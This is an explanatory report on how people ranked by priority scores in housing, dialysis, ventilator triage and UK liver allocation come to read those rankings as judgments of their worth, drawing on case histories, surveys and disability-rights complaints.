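# How automated priority scores are read as moral judgments by the people they rank

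## What a priority score measures and how it can be taken as a verdict

A priority score is a number or category that ranks people for help, scrutiny or credit. It can come from a fixed rule, such as a point for every month on a waiting list, or from a statistical model built on records of what happened to similar people. Hospitals use scores to decide who gets a donor liver, housing agencies to decide which homeless person gets the next apartment, benefit offices to choose whose claim to check, and lenders to decide who gets a loan. In this report, "recipient" means the person who has the score, whether or not it leads to any help.

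Some people take a low ranking as a judgment of their worth, honesty or character. Others blame bad luck, a clerical error or an indifferent office. We need evidence to know which reaction is common and what triggers it, and the answer may differ between kidney patients and people refused a bank loan. It helps to look first at how the ranking works, because a person's place depends partly on factors that have nothing to do with them.

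### From a score to a cut-off

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, use a simple model of a common arrangement in which an agency sorts people into ranked categories and serves them from the top down until the budget runs out. Suppose a city has 100 homes to give, with 60 people in its top category, 80 in the second and 200 in the third. All 60 people in the top category get a home. If the city draws lots for the remaining 40 homes among the 80 people in the second category, each has a one in two chance. Nobody in the third category gets a home.

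The cut-off is the score at which help starts or stops. Here it falls inside the second category, but it would move if the city built more homes or if the other applicants changed. If one more person joins the top category, the chance of getting a home for everyone in the second drops from 40/80 to 39/80, even though their own circumstances and scores stay the same.

Moon and Guha also argue that scarcity makes a ranking feel worse to people ranked low. They took shelter counts from a large North American city and imagined a rule that houses families before single adults, with homes for only 5% of the shelter population. Refugee claimants would then have a 5.5% chance of a home and everyone else 4.4%. A planner sees a gap of about one percentage point, but a shelter resident who isn't a claimant may see that claimants' chances are 26% better. Reserving a fixed share of homes for each category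 would halve that relative gap, to 13%. This is a plausible guess about how the queue looks to the people in it, but it is based on arithmetic, not on asking them.

### What the score stands for

Priority scores measure different things. Some measure need, which is how badly off a person is, or will be, without help. Others measure expected benefit, which is how much better the person is likely to do with help than without it. A lender's score mostly measures the lender's risk of losing money. Other scores count waiting time or past conduct. Counting conduct introduces desert, the idea that people can gain or lose a claim to help because of what they have done.

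Very few of these can go straight into a formula, so agencies use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they care about, such as hospital visits for ill health. A proxy can be wrong for ordinary reasons, as when a sick person who never goes to the hospital is counted as healthy.

Moral worth, unlike all of these, is the standing a person has simply as a person, and most allocation rules treat it as equal for everyone. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* argues that this equality makes social usefulness a problematic basis for allocating organs. It adds that the two remaining aims, helping the worst-off and getting the most benefit, often conflict.

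In a hypothetical case, one apartment is available and three people want it. The agency has good estimates of each person's chance of being securely housed a year from now.

| | Without the apartment | With the apartment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Omar | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Lena | 60% | 95% | 35 points |

A score for need ranks people by the first column, worst first, so the order is Ruth, Omar, Lena. A score for expected benefit uses the last column and gives Omar, Lena, Ruth. An agency worried about failed tenancies might score people on how likely they are to stay housed if they get the place, which gives Lena, Omar, Ruth. All three scores are defensible, and each puts a different person first, even though nobody's worth or circumstances have changed.

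Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, takes the three rules from the political theorist Jon Elster, who used the name "local justice" for the principles by which particular institutions hand out scarce goods. The institutions Elster describes also use queues, lotteries, quotas and influence. As Das notes, no single rule is best everywhere. Homelessness services in most of the United States mainly prioritize the people in greatest need, selective schools often pick whoever will end up strongest, and battlefield medics treat whoever will improve most. Cookson and Dolan, in *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, report that members of the public who discussed four hypothetical patients in small groups seemed to want a mixture of need, maximum benefit and equality.

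It would be too quick to conclude that Ruth has nothing to read into her place. Somebody picked the column. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, insist that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation", and the point carries over to housing. They sort eight principles into four families:

- treating people equally (a lottery, or first come, first served)
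- favoring the worst-off (sickest first, or youngest first)
- maximizing total benefit (most lives saved, or most years of life)
- promoting or rewarding usefulness (priority for people whose work will save others, or for people who have already made a sacrifice)

Persad and colleagues reject first come, first served, because it favors people with money and connections, and they also reject sickest first. So the agency that ranks Ruth last has made a value judgment, but it has not obviously judged Ruth to be worth less than Omar. Persad and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss essential health workers, who get priority for treatment so that they can help others. That priority does not mean the workers count for more in themselves.

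Ruth may not see it that way. Das says that transplant systems commonly put sicker patients first, even where treating healthier ones sooner might save more life overall. Das suggests this is because passing over the sickest makes people feel that anyone could be abandoned, but cites no survey of patients to support this.

### The Seattle committee

People who suspect that a priority score reflects someone's judgment of their character have at least one well-documented precedent. In 1960 a Seattle physician, Belding Scribner, devised a tube that let patients with failed kidneys use a dialysis machine repeatedly. The city's new kidney center could treat only a handful of people, and the rest would die within weeks. Doctors ruled out patients who were medically unsuitable, and a committee of seven volunteers chose among those who remained.

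The journalist Shana Alexander made the committee famous in *LIFE* magazine. According to Alexander (1962), its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon, who worked anonymously and did not know the patients' names. They listed the factors they would weigh: age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and "future potential". At one meeting, which Alexander pieced together from the members' memories, they had two places and five candidates. The surgeon called one man's active church work "an indication to me of character and moral strength". The committee gave places to that man, a businessman named John Myers, and to an aircraft worker with six children. It turned down a chemist, an accountant and a housewife who could not afford to move to Seattle.

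The members used no numerical score, but their process, like a scoring system, had a list of factors, an order, and a cut-off that depended on the number of machines. At their first meeting they had talked about drawing straws. Several were plainly uneasy, and the banker told Alexander he coped by deciding that they were only choosing subjects for an experiment.

Two academic critics, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, were less forgiving in 1967. Sanford's legal history of dialysis, *What Scribner Wrought*, quotes their complaint that the committee measured people by a "middle-class suburban value system", and that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys".

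The committee's weighing of character was the most shocking filter, but probably not the one that excluded the most people. A former director of the kidney center estimates, in the University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, that the committee saw about 80 medically suitable cases between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60. Medical screening or age limits had already excluded far more people. Sanford reports that the center also expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years.

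Three patients who spoke about the committee's choice did not describe it as a verdict on anyone's merit, even though merit was on the committee's list. Myers told Alexander that "somebody has to pick and choose" as long as places are short, and that he was surprised anyone would take the job. Nancy Spaeth, whom the committee selected at 19, recalled two days of psychological testing and no meeting with the people who decided. She thought they were basically looking for patients without other illnesses or psychological problems. In a 1965 television documentary that Sanford describes, a patient named Donald Duff said he did not know whether others had failed for medical or psychological reasons or because of the $30,000. But all three got treatment, and most of the people who had reason to feel judged were dead.

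The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, once there was enough money to treat everyone suitable, and a federal program followed in 1972. Official ethics has since turned against judging patients by social worth. The American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022) rules it out and accepts urgency of need and likely benefit as criteria.

### Why a ranking might carry a message

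Modern rules mostly leave out social worth, but people can still take them as a verdict on their worth. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have each offered an explanation, and they disagree about where that impression comes from.

In the group-value model of psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, people care about fair procedures because they infer from them where they stand in a group they belong to. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, list the cues that matter most: signs that the authority treats people with the dignity due to a full member, that it cares about their needs and is trying to be fair, and that it decides on the facts. When these signs are missing, people may infer that they have second-class status.

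Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998), in *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model*, tested the idea in an experiment with 117 Berkeley students. Each student took a short test of social perception and received a randomly assigned score of 97% or 43%. The grader either marked every answer and offered to discuss the results, or said "I don't have time for this" and glanced at the first page. When the grader came from Berkeley, students rated how much others respected them at 5.36 out of 7 after careful grading and 4.64 after careless grading. When she came from Stanford, the rival university, how she graded made no significant difference.

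That is decent support for the model, with some exceptions. Self-esteem did not change significantly here, and several students decided that the grader was having a bad day. In a second experiment, a supervisor awarded points by e-mail, and rudeness lowered felt respect only when he was from the students' own university, Berkeley, and the award was poor. When a Stanford supervisor gave a poor award, rudeness raised felt respect. A poor award from a Berkeley supervisor also went with lower self-esteem whether he was polite or rude, so the result itself can hurt. The researchers dropped eight participants who had asked the supervisor direct questions, such as whether he was a real human being, so the findings are about an authority that people took to be a person. They also don't show whether someone on a housing list sees the housing office as part of "us". If not, its carelessness should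 hurt less under the model.

Political scientists describe a deservingness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people sort those who need help into the unlucky, who deserve it, and the lazy, who don't. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, treat it as one of several theories of how the public allocates services. They showed 747 online respondents pairs of invented people and asked who should get, or lose, a service. The choices depended heavily on the service, and no single theory explained them all. Respondents thought it fair to consider upbringing for affordable housing but not for a COVID drug, and they favored older people for palliative care but younger people for life-saving treatment.

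For this heuristic to affect how a recipient such as Ruth feels, she would have to know that people think this way and assume that the agency's score sorts people the same way. That is quite possible, particularly where the score comes with a label. In *Conceptualizing Algorithmic Stigmatization*, Andalibi, Pyle and colleagues (2023) borrow a demanding test from sociology, in which a label stigmatizes when it also attaches a stereotype, sets people apart and lowers their status, and when someone has the power to enforce these effects. "Category two" on a housing list might be harmless, while "high risk" is more likely to stigmatize. Their argument draws on existing literature about student risk scores and suicide detection on social media, and they don't test what recipients themselves infer from a score.

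Anderson and Pildes argue in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) that actions have public meanings, so an action can express an attitude that nobody involved feels or intends. Teenagers who blare a car horn at midnight to call a friend express a lack of consideration for the neighbors, though they never thought about them. A law that strips Black citizens of the vote expresses contempt even if every legislator who passed it felt none and only wanted white votes. Matthew Adler had doubted that it makes sense to worry about the attitudes a state expresses. Anderson and Pildes reply that a group has an attitude when its members jointly commit to expressing it as a body, so a block association can be friendly to a neighbor whom every member privately dislikes. By the same reasoning, a housing agency could apply a rule that expresses disdain even if all its caseworkers are kind.

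Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, adds a condition about power to the account, arguing that an act wrongfully discriminates when it expresses denigration and the actor has power over the person. Hellman wants to explain why segregation wronged even those who defied it and felt no humiliation. On this view, people's feelings about a score don't settle whether it demeans them. Hellman also recognizes that laws are harder to judge when their symbolic meaning is less clear than segregation's, as most scoring formulas' seem to be. In the later dispute over ventilators, people disagreed about whether a lower survival estimate for a disabled patient expresses anything about the value of that patient's life.

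These explanations point to two inferences that recipients might draw. In judgment by criterion, they infer something about their worth from what the score counts, as in "they take points off for my eviction, so they think I'm irresponsible." In judgment by treatment, they infer something about their standing from how the agency scored, told or ignored them, as in "nobody even read my form." The expressive account and the deservingness heuristic mostly concern the criterion, and the group-value model concerns treatment. Persad and colleagues warn that rewarding a healthy lifestyle would require "intrusive, and demeaning inquiries", so using a criterion based on conduct may also lead to bad treatment. A recipient can also draw neither inference and see only a shortage, as Myers seems to have done.

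### What each kind of evidence can show

Recipients' own words are the most direct evidence that anyone feels judged, and they can reveal which detail made them feel that way. They are poor evidence of how common the feeling is, because interviewers hear only from people willing to talk and sometimes, as in the extreme case of Seattle, only from those who got the help.

Surveys can measure how often recipients take a score as a moral judgment, if they reach people on both sides of the cut-off, but they are less able to show why. Smith and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, polite treatment and good results tend to occur together, and that people who are unsure of their own worth may be quicker to see a slight. A survey that links feeling insulted to scoring low could therefore reflect the score itself, how politely people were treated, or how secure they feel about their own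 worth.

Advocates often know a rule better than the people it ranks, and can say exactly what is objectionable in a criterion that no recipient has seen. Sanders and Dukeminier did this for the Seattle committee. But they were academics whom the committee had never ranked, and their essay is not evidence that rejected patients felt like misunderstood nonconformists.

In a vignette experiment, people react to an invented situation that the researchers vary at random. Only the chosen detail differs between groups, so this is the best design for finding out what causes a reaction. Hannan and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a similar design that varies many attributes at once, and they cite earlier work in which such choices came within two percentage points of real behavior. That work concerned people choosing between others, so it doesn't show how well people can predict their own feelings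 about being passed over. Seattle's banker made such a prediction when he told Alexander "I'd feel bitter" if he applied for dialysis and was denied it.

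## Ventilator triage scores and disabled people

In early 2020, hospitals in several countries expected to run out of ventilators. Many American states and hospitals had plans for rationing treatment during a shortage, known as crisis standards of care. Some of the plans ranked patients with a priority score, and some excluded people with particular conditions. Disabled people and their organizations read the plans, and many concluded that the people who wrote them thought disabled lives were worth less.

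Very few of these readers ever received a score, because hospitals mostly found enough ventilators. They were reacting to a published rule. The evidence comes mainly from advocates and from disabled people predicting what a hospital would do to them, though they had far more at stake than the average participant in a vignette experiment.

### From organ failure to a place in line

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) was a model policy for hospitals, and the North Carolina Healthcare Association's *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020) adapted it. The March 2020 version of the Pittsburgh policy starts with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). A clinician rates the patient's lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain, each from 0 (working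 normally) to 4 (failing badly). The six ratings add up to a total between 0 and 24, and a higher total means the patient is more likely to die in the hospital.

The policy turns that total into points, and fewer points mean higher priority. A SOFA total below 6 gets 1 point, 6 to 9 gets 2, 10 to 12 gets 3, and anything higher gets 4. Patients get 2 more points for a major illness that shortens life, such as moderately severe chronic lung disease, or 4 more if they will probably die within a year anyway. Those with 1 to 3 points are in the red group, which gets ventilators first. Those with 4 or 5 are orange, and those with 6 to 8 are yellow. Twice a day, hospital leaders decide how many groups they can treat, so the cut-off moves with the supply of ventilators. If two patients tie, the younger one goes first, and a lottery settles any remaining ties. A separate triage team ranks the patients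 so that their own doctors don't have to.

Disability can affect the SOFA score through its brain rating, which uses the Glasgow Coma Scale. The scale gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A full 15 points adds nothing to the SOFA total, while 10 to 12 adds 2.

Suppose Dana and Paul both arrive wide awake, with equally bad pneumonia and the same chronic lung disease. Paul also has paraplegia from an old spinal injury, which doesn't affect his chance of surviving. The examiner asks each of them to wiggle their toes. Paul can't, so the examiner gives him 1 mark for movement, for a total of 10 out of 15.

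| | Dana | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 3 |
| Circulation | 1 | 1 |
| Kidneys | 1 | 1 |
| Liver and clotting | 0 | 0 |
| Brain | 0 | 2 |
| **SOFA total** | **5** | **7** |
| Points for SOFA | 1 | 2 |
| Points for chronic lung disease | 2 | 2 |
| **Priority score** | **3 (red)** | **4 (orange)** |

If the hospital can treat only the red group, Dana gets a ventilator and Paul doesn't.

The examiner has made a mistake. The scale counts the *best* motor response, so Paul should get all 6 marks for squeezing a hand when asked. Someone paralyzed in all four limbs is at greater risk of this mistake, because the examiner has to think of another request, such as sticking out the tongue. A person with cerebral palsy who has never spoken can similarly lose marks for speech. In each case the coma scale is a poor proxy, because a long-standing disability lowers the score as if it were new brain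 damage. Paul would lose his place because of his disability, even though nobody had judged the value of his life.

He would also struggle to challenge it. Pittsburgh let patients appeal a first decision only if they claimed the triage team had miscalculated, and the team would then recalculate. Recalculating would correct an arithmetic error, but not a wrong coma score unless someone examined him again. Some later plans addressed this. The *Crisis Care Triage Algorithm* (2022), a flow chart for hospital staff, includes a step for making reasonable modifications for people with underlying disabilities and a pause to look for bias.

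In its revised policy, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), the University of Pittsburgh cited evidence that SOFA predicted COVID deaths poorly and was skewed in ways that would unfairly disadvantage Black patients. The university preferred a different severity score, LAPS2.

### Exclusion lists and the complaints of 2020

Some plans excluded some patients before anyone compared their scores. Desert Care Network's *Crisis Care Guidelines*, from a California hospital group, gave staff a table of conditions that could make a patient ineligible for intensive care or a ventilator.

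Pittsburgh's drafters refused to use exclusion lists, partly because of how people would read them. In March 2020 they warned that the public might take an exclusion to mean that some groups were "not worth saving", and worried about losing public trust in an emergency. In the 2021 version they wrote that exclusions will make many people feel this way, and called the resulting perceptions of discrimination "justified".

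A 2010 Alabama state document allegedly allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc of the United States complained about it to the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on March 24, 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*.

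The office announced a settlement 15 days later in HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). Alabama agreed to take the old criteria off its websites and state publicly that they were not in effect. It also promised to keep similar exclusions, and strict age cut-offs, out of future plans. The office closed the case without finding the state liable.

Alabama had issued new guidelines on February 28, almost a month before the complaint. But the 2010 criteria were still on some state web pages, and the office couldn't tell whether parts of them still applied. A family who found the old page had good reason to be frightened, even if no hospital would have followed it.

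The National Catholic Register's *Alabama Removes Disability Triage Guidelines After HHS Complaint* quotes Roger Severino, who ran the office, responding to the exclusion by insisting that people with intellectual disabilities must not be treated as "less fit, or less worthy, of having their lives saved". This is an official's reading of a complaint that advocates wrote, so it can't show how many disabled Alabamians felt judged. Still, it takes very little interpretation to read the exclusion as a judgment of worth. The rule is close to a pure case of judgment by criterion because it turns people away for a named diagnosis, whatever their chances of recovery.

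Tennessee's earlier guidance excluded people with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, if they needed help with daily activities. Needing help to dress does little to predict whether a person will survive pneumonia. Advocates complained there too, and the state revised its plan in June. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) describes this as the office's fourth such resolution with a state. Pennsylvania had already reached a similar agreement (The Washington Times, 2020).

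Pittsburgh's policy had no exclusions, but it also changed. The March version gave extra points for moderate Alzheimer's disease and for cancer with an expected survival of less than ten years. A later version (University of Pittsburgh, 2020) gave them only for a severely limited life expectancy. The 2021 version counts only illnesses likely to kill the patient within a year, so a person expected to live 3 more years ranks the same as one expected to live 30. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's and middling organ damage could have gone from 4 points (the orange group) to 2 points (the red group). After consulting disability experts, the drafters also dropped their list of example illnesses, because busy staff might apply it as a blanket rule.

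### England's frailty scale

In England the argument was about a scale that doctors already used for older patients. On March 20, 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the health service, told hospitals to assess adults on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale and to consider the result when deciding on intensive care. The scale runs from 1, very fit, to 9, terminally ill, and depends largely on how much help a person needs. Doctors were to ask whether intensive care was appropriate for patients who scored 5 or more.

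Canadian geriatricians had designed the scale for old people, for whom needing help with washing and dressing is often a sign of failing health. A healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability might have needed the same help since childhood. That person could score 7, a level at which people are described in the scale as seeming stable and not at high risk of dying soon. Needing daily help strengthens a person's claim to support in most public services, but in ventilator triage it could count against them.

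Disability charities, including Mencap, objected at once. On March 25, five days after issuing the guidance, NICE amended it to say that doctors should not use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, and should assess them individually instead. NICE had taken a measure that worked for one group and applied it to everybody. It had never told anyone to rank patients by the value of their lives, but families had no easy way to know that.

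### The fear of losing one's own ventilator

People who used a ventilator at home also worried that a hospital might take it away and give it to someone with better odds. *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* (Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin, 2020) quotes Alice Wong, a disability activist who used a ventilator. Wong imagined catching the virus and meeting a doctor who would read her chart, look at her and see "a waste of their efforts and precious resources". She wrote that he "might even take my ventilator".

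Wong feared a person's opinion, and the situation she imagined involved no scoring formula. Pittsburgh's policy had a triage team decide using a fixed list of points, which its drafters hoped would make decisions more objective. For someone who expects a bedside doctor to give up on her, a score that leaves out quality of life could be a protection. It could also look like the same prejudice in numerical form, especially if she had just read about Alabama.

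Reynolds and colleagues knew of no hospital that was planning to take personal ventilators, but the idea had come up before. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine reported that the World Health Organization wanted chronic-care patients included in triage with everyone else, whereas the Veterans Health Administration had chosen not to take their ventilators. In April 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York authorized the National Guard to collect spare ventilators. One Long Island nursing home gave a hospital 11 unused machines and kept 5.

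Experts also disagreed about what the rules meant. Ari Ne'eman wrote in the *New York Times* that New York's 2015 guidelines would let hospitals take ventilators from long-term users who came in for treatment. Joseph Fins, who had served on the task force behind the guidelines, said this reading was incorrect. An ordinary ventilator user would have struggled to settle the question by reading the document. Complaints to the Office for Civil Rights about Kansas and New York asked for explicit protection.

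Reynolds and colleagues argue that a long-term user's ventilator is more like part of the body than a piece of equipment, since the person can't live without it and it shapes how they and others understand who they are. They conclude that taking it would be an assault, even if it saved more lives overall. They also make the practical argument that people who fear losing a ventilator will stay away from the hospital when they need care. This argument holds even if the fear is mistaken, and hospitals could easily address the fear by stating, as Pittsburgh's 2021 policy does, that they won't take the machines.

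That promise is limited because a home ventilator may be too weak for someone whose lungs are failing badly from COVID. The user would then need a more powerful hospital machine and would go through the same triage as everybody else.

### How doctors rate disabled people's lives

Wong's guess about the doctor was plausible. *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (Gerhart et al., 1994) surveyed 233 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors and asked them to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92% of people who had such injuries. Of the staff, 17% expected to have an average or better quality of life, while 86% of the injured people said they had one.

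The gap is large, but the comparison group had survived and had time to adapt, and somebody injured last week might answer differently. The survey is also old. But *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health Care* (Iezzoni et al., 2021) reports a similar result from a national survey of 714 practicing US physicians, 82.4% of whom said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people. That study did not ask disabled people the same question. Some of the physicians may also have been thinking of bad housing and missing services rather than disability itself.

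The two surveys show why a disabled person might distrust any step that relies on a doctor's judgment, though neither shows that a doctor ever denied anyone a ventilator. Even the 2021 Pittsburgh policy includes such a step. Doctors use "individualized clinical judgment" to decide whether a patient will probably die within a year. If they decide that the patient will, they add 4 points, as many as the worst possible score for hospital survival. A doctor who thinks a patient has a poor quality of life may also underestimate how long that patient will live.

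A provider association told HHS about a case in which something like this may have happened, although no score was involved. A 25-year-old woman with a developmental disability became poorly responsive, and her doctors referred her to a hospice. Then a relative mentioned that her behavior had changed suddenly. A second opinion led to surgery on the shunt in her brain, and she lived for many more years. The association thought a mistaken assumption about her usual quality of life might have led to the referral.

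### What the survival defense covers

Bioethicists who defended triage scores replied that a patient's chance of survival doesn't measure what their life is worth. If one patient has an 80% chance of surviving on a ventilator and another has a 20% chance, giving it to the first is more likely to save a life, whichever of them is disabled. Over ten such choices, the hospital would expect to save eight people instead of two. Pittsburgh's drafters also offer a justification that doesn't depend on adding up lives. They argue that everyone has a claim to protection from early death, and that society should meet as many of these claims as it can.

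This is a good defense of one criterion, the chance of leaving the hospital alive. It partly covers death expected within a year, since treatment that adds a few weeks helps a patient much less than treatment that adds decades. It doesn't cover longer life expectancy, because a person who would live five years after treatment has still survived. Counting those years requires a further argument, that saving more years matters as well as saving more people. Pittsburgh made that argument in March 2020 but later backed away from it. The defense also doesn't cover quality of life, a need for daily help, or the exclusion of a whole diagnosis, unless treatment would fail for everyone who has it. The tie-breaker in favor of the young rests on a different idea, that people who die young have missed more of life's stages. There too, the drafters denied measuring anybody's "intrinsic worth".

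The defense also assumes that the estimate is right, and for Paul it was wrong.

A deeper objection, which applies even when the estimate is accurate, is that some people have poor odds because they have had poor care, or none, for years. Pittsburgh's drafters accept this about poor patients and patients of color, and they subtract a point from the score of anyone from a highly disadvantaged neighborhood. They make no such correction for disability. They suggest instead that some people with life-shortening conditions, who tend to fall seriously ill younger, would benefit from the tie-breaker for younger patients, although it applies only when patients are tied.

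Supporters of saving the most lives often argue that everyone would choose this rule in advance because it gives each person the best chance. That argument works for people who have no idea where they would rank. A person with advanced muscle disease has a fairly good idea, and can reasonably see the rule as one that other people have chosen to their disadvantage. But this is a complaint about fairness, which someone can make without reading the rule as a judgment that they are worthless.

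Reynolds and colleagues think that many disabled people did read triage scores as judgments of their worth. They write that arguments over triage can seem like "a referendum on the worth" of disabled people's lives, and they connect the protocols to other messages from the time, such as news reports that kept reassuring the public that only old people and people with underlying conditions were dying. Some disabled activists responded, "Do they not know we can read?" Someone who has just heard such a report probably won't read a points table as a neutral forecast. This evidence supports the expressive view that a rule's meaning depends partly on its setting, but it comes from activists and scholars and doesn't show how widespread the reaction was.

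*Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Daugherty Biddison et al., 2018) describes 15 half-day forums across Maryland, where 324 people, both members of the public and health and disaster professionals, discussed six principles for allocating ventilators in a flu pandemic. Participants favored giving priority to people likely to survive, in both the short and the long term, but didn't want survival to be the only criterion. They differed most from earlier expert recommendations on whether to take a ventilator away from a patient already using one.

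The Maryland participants gave weight to long-term survival, the criterion that Pittsburgh later dropped because it disadvantaged disabled people. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that the participants were helping to design a rule and most of them had no particular reason to expect a low rank. Their answers are good evidence of what a broad public will accept, but we can learn little from them about how it feels to be the person with six points.

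### The federal rule in 2026

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars disability discrimination in programs that take federal money, which include most American hospitals. In 2024 HHS updated its regulations under that law and added a section on medical treatment that covers many of the complaints from 2020. Under the new section, a hospital may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes, because staff think a disabled person will be a burden on others, or because they believe a disabled person's life has less value. *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), published in the Federal Register, contains the new text and HHS's explanation of it.

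HHS confirmed that its disability discrimination rule applies to crisis standards of care. A hospital can't exclude everyone with a given disability unless treatment would be futile for all of them, so it generally can't refuse ventilators to people with Down syndrome as a group. A disability should not lower someone's priority for treatment of a separate illness unless the disability is so severe that the treatment wouldn't work or the patient would die before or shortly after leaving the hospital. Some disabled patients may also need longer on a ventilator before doctors decide whether it is helping. HHS thus accepted the survival defense for the criterion it fits best and tightly limited the others. *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2025), HHS's letter explaining the rule, states that doctors may still consider a patient's prognosis.

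In May 2026 HHS postponed the 2024 rule's deadlines for accessible websites by a year and said it would consider proposing further changes. Disability Scoop's *Feds To Reconsider Rule Barring Disability Discrimination In Healthcare* (2026) took this to mean that the whole rule might be revised, while *OCR extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Section 504*, from the law firm Reed Smith, took it to be about digital access. HHS has said that any such proposal would let the public comment on "the substance of the 2024 final rule", including any changes to the web requirements, so the broader reading seems at least possible.

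On September 23, 2026, a federal court in Texas approved a settlement that struck the community integration provisions from a 2024 rule. Those provisions concern disabled people's right to receive services in the community rather than in institutions. The Justice Department had declined to defend them, according to NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026). Seven advocacy groups denounced the order in DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026) but noted that it left the rest of the 2024 rule in place. HHS then issued a rule that removes Section 504 protection from people with gender dysphoria, which DREDF (2026) also condemned.

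The section on medical treatment is still in force as of December 2026. A federally funded hospital that adopted Alabama's 2010 criteria now would almost certainly violate it.

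## Waiting lists for organs and a vaccine queue

Few people learned where they ranked for a ventilator, but liver patients in Britain, kidney patients in the United States and trainee doctors at Stanford did get a place in line. The main factors in each formula are public. Most of what is known about how these patients and doctors reacted comes from journalists and charities, who tend to hear from people with a complaint.

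### Britain's Transplant Benefit Score

About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver at any one time. Since March 2018 a computer has ranked most of the adults among them whenever a suitable donor dies of a brain injury. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the rule. The Transplant Benefit Score is a patient's expected survival with the liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and type of liver disease, and 6 about the donor. The highest scorer gets the first offer. Because the score depends partly on the donor, patients have no fixed place in line.

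The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service chose benefit as a mix of two other goals, treating the sickest first and getting the most years out of each liver.

But the score counts only the first five years. Suppose a liver would suit both Nina, who is 30, and George, who is 62.

| | Nina | George |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, no transplant | 3.4 | 2.2 |
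| Years alive out of the next five, transplant | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| **Gain within five years** | **1.2** | **2.2** |
| Total years left, no transplant | 6 | 2.5 |
| Total years left, transplant | 25 | 13 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **19** | **10.5** |

George gets the liver, although Nina would gain nearly twice as many years over a lifetime. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers capped the benefit they counted at five years because they had no data for a longer period. In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap would understate what younger patients gain.

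Narayanan and colleagues also point out that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. The second row of the table therefore varies little between patients, and the ranking depends mostly on the first row, which is how long they would live without a new liver. Although the score has "benefit" in its name, it mostly measures need. This makes George's place easier to defend, since he is more likely to die soon. It also means that a young patient's low score is largely a prediction that they will survive the wait.

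It is less clear how much more a young patient would gain over a lifetime. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients with and without transplants, and puts the gain at 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years from 70 onward. The youngest adults therefore gain less than those aged 50 to 69. But the study's measure also counts years only up to a fixed point, though one later than five years, so it probably understates the gain for the young too.

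Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days for a liver transplant, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the difference had grown to 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*.

### What liver patients objected to

Sarah Meredith, who has cystic fibrosis, joined the list in July 2021 and was still waiting two years later, at 31. She told BBC News that she thought her age and her rare combination of conditions put her at a disadvantage. Shona McFadyen, who had waited almost four years before her transplant, said, "Young people deserve as much of a chance as older people." Both women thought the system unfair to people like them, but neither is reported as saying that it made her feel worth less.

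Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients found the age gap particularly unfair because younger people were more often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older patients had more often damaged their livers by drinking. The surgeon Nigel Heaton made a similar point to BBC News about his own young patients. The score uses the type of disease to predict survival but does not penalize patients for having caused it. Critics of the Seattle dialysis committee complained that it judged character, but if Trivedi reports these patients correctly, some of them would like the score to take more account of what patients deserve, because they expect to rank higher as a result.

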